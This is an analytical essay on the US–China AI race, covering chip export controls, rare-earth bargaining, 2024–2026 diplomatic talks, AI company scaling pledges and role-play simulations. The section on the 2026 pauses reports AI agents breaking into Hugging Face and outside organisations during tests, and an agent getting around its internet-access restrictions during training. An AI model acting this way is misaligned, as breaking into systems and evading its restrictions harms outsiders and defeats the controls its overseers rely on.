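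Vaynman and Volpe's cartel gives private companies a reason to cooperate, which most arms treaties never needed to do. It is also more modest than a limit on capabilities. If a civilian research system could quickly design weapons or better AI, clearly labeling military systems would do little to reassure a rival. The cartel seems better suited to drones and military software than to a race for superintelligence, although inspection habits formed on those easier cases might help with superintelligence too.

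### How AI differs from earlier weapons

| | Battleships, 1921 | Nuclear missiles, 1972 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can rivals measure it?** | Yes | They can count launchers by satellite | They can partly count chips, but not capability |
| **Can its owner give it up?** | Yes, and rebuilding takes years | Missiles yes, knowledge no | Chips yes, knowledge and hidden copies no |
| **How far behind is the follower?** | Years | Four years for multiple warheads | Six to seven months, by ChinaTalk's estimate |
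| **Does it speed up its own growth?** | No | No | Increasingly |
| **Who owns it?** | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| **Would an accident harm both sides?** | Rarely | Yes, if it started a war | Yes, if people lost control of the AI |

In the formal models, a build-up wins peaceful concessions because the rival can see it. It is much harder to see who is ahead in AI. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model while another leads in robotics, cyber defence or the use of AI in factories. KPBS reports that Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures, while ChinaTalk puts them more than six months behind. Self-improvement is even harder to observe because, as The New Indian Express notes, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The result that a build-up wins concessions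 therefore applies less well to AI, and the models in which states fight because they misjudge each other apply better. Limits on chips are more promising than limits on capability because other countries can check them more easily. The 1963 test ban likewise covered only tests that others could detect.

AI is also hard to trade away in a bargain. The United States could scrap half-built battleships in 1922, and everyone knew that replacing them would take years. A company can delete an AI model, but nobody can prove that no copy survives, and its engineers still know how to make another. Chadefaux's argument that states can avoid war by trading away some of their power is therefore weaker for AI models than for the chips that run them. AI also earns money and does useful work, so the leader would be giving up income as well as strength. Chadefaux identified this combination of income and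 strength as the most serious obstacle to such bargains. The engineers' knowledge does help an agreement in one way, because a country that pauses can restart if the other cheats.

AI leaders' short lead over their rivals weakens the argument for waiting to negotiate. Dulles could recommend patience in 1955 because he expected the American advantage to last. An AI company whose rivals are a few months behind may have little advantage left to bargain with by the time talks begin. But rapid copying reduces the danger of preventive war, which Bas and Coe find more likely when a shift in power will last. It may also bring rivals sooner to the rough equality at which the superpowers signed most of their treaties, although Gan finds that closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

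If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could become a large one before the follower has time to copy the leader's advances. This strengthens the results on preventive war, because Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts in a single period. It also makes gradual concessions less promising, because in Fearon's arming model a state that builds much faster than its rival attacks at once. But better AI does not immediately make a country stronger. Bauschard notes that military drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Putting these in place is slower, which would give the follower time to adapt or a last chance to attack.

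Uber and the cruise missile both gained supporters who resisted limits, and this lesson applies more strongly to AI because private companies own it. A government that wanted to trade away an AI capability would first have to overrule companies, investors and customers. Amodei thinks companies that want to slow down together would need an exemption from American competition law. A foreign government may still see a company's AI as a weapon of the state. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers drew this connection after a Google DeepMind program beat human champions at the board game Go.

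Anthropic follows a version of building strength first. Amodei argues that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, partly by attracting the best staff, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. Anthropic's lead does give it influence over other companies' standards, but those standards don't limit anyone's capabilities unless rivals also accept limits.

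The shared danger of an accident makes a deal more valuable, which weakens the comparison with an ordinary arms race. It can also reverse the usual advantage of strength. Racing also endangers the country that races, so a threat to race is more believable from a government that worries less about accidents. The more careful side may therefore have to concede more, as in pollution talks where other countries have kept polluting beforehand.

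The *New Indian Express* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a follower sprints while the leader pauses. The follower stops when it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but restricting its chips does not make it stop. If the model is right, evidence about accidents could do more to bring about an agreement than a larger lead would. But the follower has to believe the evidence, and Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who says he once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that technology companies have strong incentives to exaggerate how dangerous AI is.

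## What governments and AI companies have done

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and these controls are the longest test so far of building a lead in AI before negotiating. There is less evidence from talks. The two governments discussed AI risks in 2023 and 2024 but did not do so again until May 2026, and AI companies announced the pauses described below in August and September 2026. These events can show what each party offered, refused and complained about, but they are too recent to show whether a lead eventually results in an agreement, which can take years. The INF Treaty, for example, was signed eight years after NATO announced that it would deploy missiles.

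### Chip controls, 2022–25

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those critical for military advantage. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slightly weaker ones for China that stayed under the limits, and the bureau tightened the limits a year later. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) describes the next round, which also restricted more chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

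In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced licensing rules for AI chips that covered most of the world. Nvidia replied that the rules risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rules.

Biden's officials had presented the controls as a matter of national security and did not offer to trade them, but Trump's officials did. In April 2025 they blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits, and in July they allowed them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

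In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the export rules. China may have gained this partly through its control over rare earths, but Nvidia had also been lobbying the administration and Congress (Pakistan Today, *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025).

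### China's rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China had been building leverage of its own. In December 2024 it retaliated against wider US chip controls by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Some car factories in the United States and Europe soon had to stop production. On 9 October China announced controls on five more elements and on foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce.

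| Measure | Imposed | Result of the truce |
|---|---|---|
| **China:** ban on selling three minerals to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended for about a year |
| **China:** licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Kept, with a promise of easier licences |
| **China:** wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| **United States:** tariff over the drug fentanyl | Early 2025 | Cut from 20 to 10 per cent |
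| **United States:** export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | September 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| **United States:** port fees on Chinese ships | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |

China also promised to buy soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and stop retaliating against American chip companies. But under the truce, each side mostly withdrew measures it had imposed less than a year earlier. Neither had conceded much compared with late 2024, and trade between them was still more restricted than it had been then.

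The suspended rule on subsidiaries was an important exception, because the United States gave up an export control, at least for a year, under pressure from a Chinese one. Semafor's *China buying more US-made goods, Washington says* (2025) credits Beijing's threats over rare earths with shifting the White House's position. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, reaches a similar conclusion. This is one of the clearest recent cases of strength winning concessions. China didn't have to spend much extra to gain that strength, because it had built its mines and refineries over decades, largely for commercial reasons.

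China also kept most of its leverage. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes the truce as an agreement to "effectively eliminate" China's current and proposed rare-earth controls. But in May 2026 China again promised to address American shortages, according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. In September the two governments were still working to restore shipments to "appropriate levels", according to the American summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

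Like Iran with the Strait of Hormuz, China can relax its restrictions on rare-earth exports and later reimpose them, so its promise to keep exporting is hard to believe. The United States has begun to pay for alternatives. In July 2025, its Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee the company a minimum price.

### The rule on data centres abroad

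A Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*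 (2026). Large AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the limit is low enough to cover fairly small customers.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H100s starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips for other customers. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

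The rule followed the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections, which strengthened officials who wanted tighter controls. Washington did not write it to have something to trade in Shenzhen, though the timing might suggest that. The government was also divided. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau publicly described the rule as written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

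The United States could still use the rule to bargain. Officials will decide on licences "on a case-by-case basis", according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve more without changing the rule. But there is no public sign that the United States has offered this in return for limits on AI.

China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the soon-to-expire suspension of its ban on the three minerals. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. China is therefore holding the ban in reserve rather than imposing it or trading it away.

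### A lead, a bargaining chip or a spur

The controls have probably helped the United States stay ahead. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that heads of China's leading AI companies complain of a shortage of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in the same article that Chinese companies are also short of money. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion at the time, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. Nobody knows how far ahead the United States would be without the controls.

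The controls worked as a bargaining chip at least once, if Lutnick's account of the H20 and the magnets is right. They have been less useful since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Huang had said in December 2025 that he didn't know whether China would accept the H200.

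One reason may be a commitment problem on the American side. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, so a company that depended on the H200 would have to worry that Washington might block that chip too. Access is worth less to buyers if Washington can withdraw it at any time, so China will concede less to get it.

Chinese commentators claim that more controls will only make their country's companies more self-sufficient, as Asia Times (2026) reports. Nvidia makes a similar argument, and both have an obvious interest in discouraging controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls didn't start the push for self-sufficiency. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers but denied them the best equipment. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", though he too has reason to say that his government's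 policy is working.

The American aims also conflict. The United States has to refuse chip sales to preserve its lead, but it has to be willing to sell to use chips in bargaining. In late 2026 it tried to do both. China could buy H200s under licence but no better chips, and had to pass a new test before renting large numbers of chips abroad.

### US–China talks on AI

American and Chinese leaders discussed the dangers of AI when they met in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times, and their governments held the first formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. According to people who attended, the Chinese side treated this as an academic question and moved the discussion to export controls. Chinese state radio, quoted by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, described the talks as professional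 and constructive, but reported that China had objected to American restrictions on the Chinese AI industry.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a "trap". A freeze on development would preserve the American lead, as the Baruch Plan would have preserved the lead in atomic bombs.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point. This was the two countries' first joint position on AI and nuclear arms. It probably required neither country to change its plans, and it included no way to check compliance.

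The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos that could break into many computer systems. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight helps with safety, but Coe and Vaynman expect a government to be wary of opening up when its rival could gain it.

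CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing used the May summit to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, China had reasons unrelated to AI safety for agreeing to talks.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses, and verification |
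| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | The agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | A written text, definitions and verification |

None of the meetings produced a limit on the training, computing power or capabilities of AI systems. The September agreement came closest to practical cooperation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, which said the next exchange would take place by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release.

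The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Such a channel could help both sides without changing who is ahead, which may be why they could agree on it.

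The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer. Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

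American officials do not want to give up their lead for an agreement. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the same interview, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning "super intelligence", his preferred term. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

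Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the size of the United States' lead over China is part of the difficulty. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country has a strong reason to accept the current gap as permanent. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship.

China might also benefit from being behind. In earlier negotiations, including those over its entry into the World Trade Organization, Beijing argued that it was less developed and obtained easier terms, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. China could make a similar argument about AI and add that American companies are the ones racing to build systems that match humans at any intellectual task. Remler doubts that China is as uninterested in such systems as it claims.

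The two governments kept talking after Shenzhen, but about other subjects. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also describes regular contacts between the two armed forces about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among their unresolved disputes. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

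### Company pledges that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have promised to restrain themselves without waiting for governments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The next year it added that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to build a dangerous system without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

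Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would now hold back a model for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Amodei applies the same condition to countries when he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

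Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a different condition, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Uber did something similar in 2013, when it dropped its restraint because competitors had not shown any.

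These conditions would have different effects in a close race. Suppose three companies each promise to pause only when they are at least six months ahead. If they are within two months of one another, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their systems become. A promise to match others' safeguards could hold among the same three companies, but only if each could see what the others were doing. A public release is easy to see, but a company that used a dangerous model only internally might not trigger the condition.

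Conditions can make a promise more believable, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind. Rivals can also see from the conditions what would persuade the company to slow down. But no outsider enforces these policies, and each company can rewrite its own.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were a test of whether companies would slow down anyway. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended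 some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused a much wider range of work on its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

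The August pauses look more like responses to an accident than restraint in the AI race. Both companies had just discovered that their systems could harm outsiders, which exposed them to lawsuits and regulation. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither required anything from its competitors. Two weeks is also too short to show whether a company would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

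The shelved model is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product because of test results, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. But a product that ignores instructions also loses customers, so OpenAI might have made the same decision without any concern for wider safety. In both months, the companies responded to problems with their own systems rather than to an offer from a rival. This fits the prediction that evidence of accidents can slow a race even when nobody has won concessions.

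Some executives want more than this. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence.

### Role-play exercises

Researchers have also used role-play to study AI crises that haven't happened. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Players choose what to research and whether to compete or cooperate, and organisers decide the outcomes.

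The organisers found that races tended to make the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Weak computer security repeatedly let players steal research that others had paid for. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely, much as the Hugging Face attack briefly changed OpenAI's plans.

The sessions help identify problems that negotiators might overlook, but they are weak evidence of how often those problems would occur. The findings come from the organisers' experience of running the games, not from a controlled comparison between sessions with large and small leads. The organisers also wrote the rules, so players may have raced partly because the game rewarded it. Players face no real consequences if they lose, which makes it easier for them than for a government to gamble on victory.
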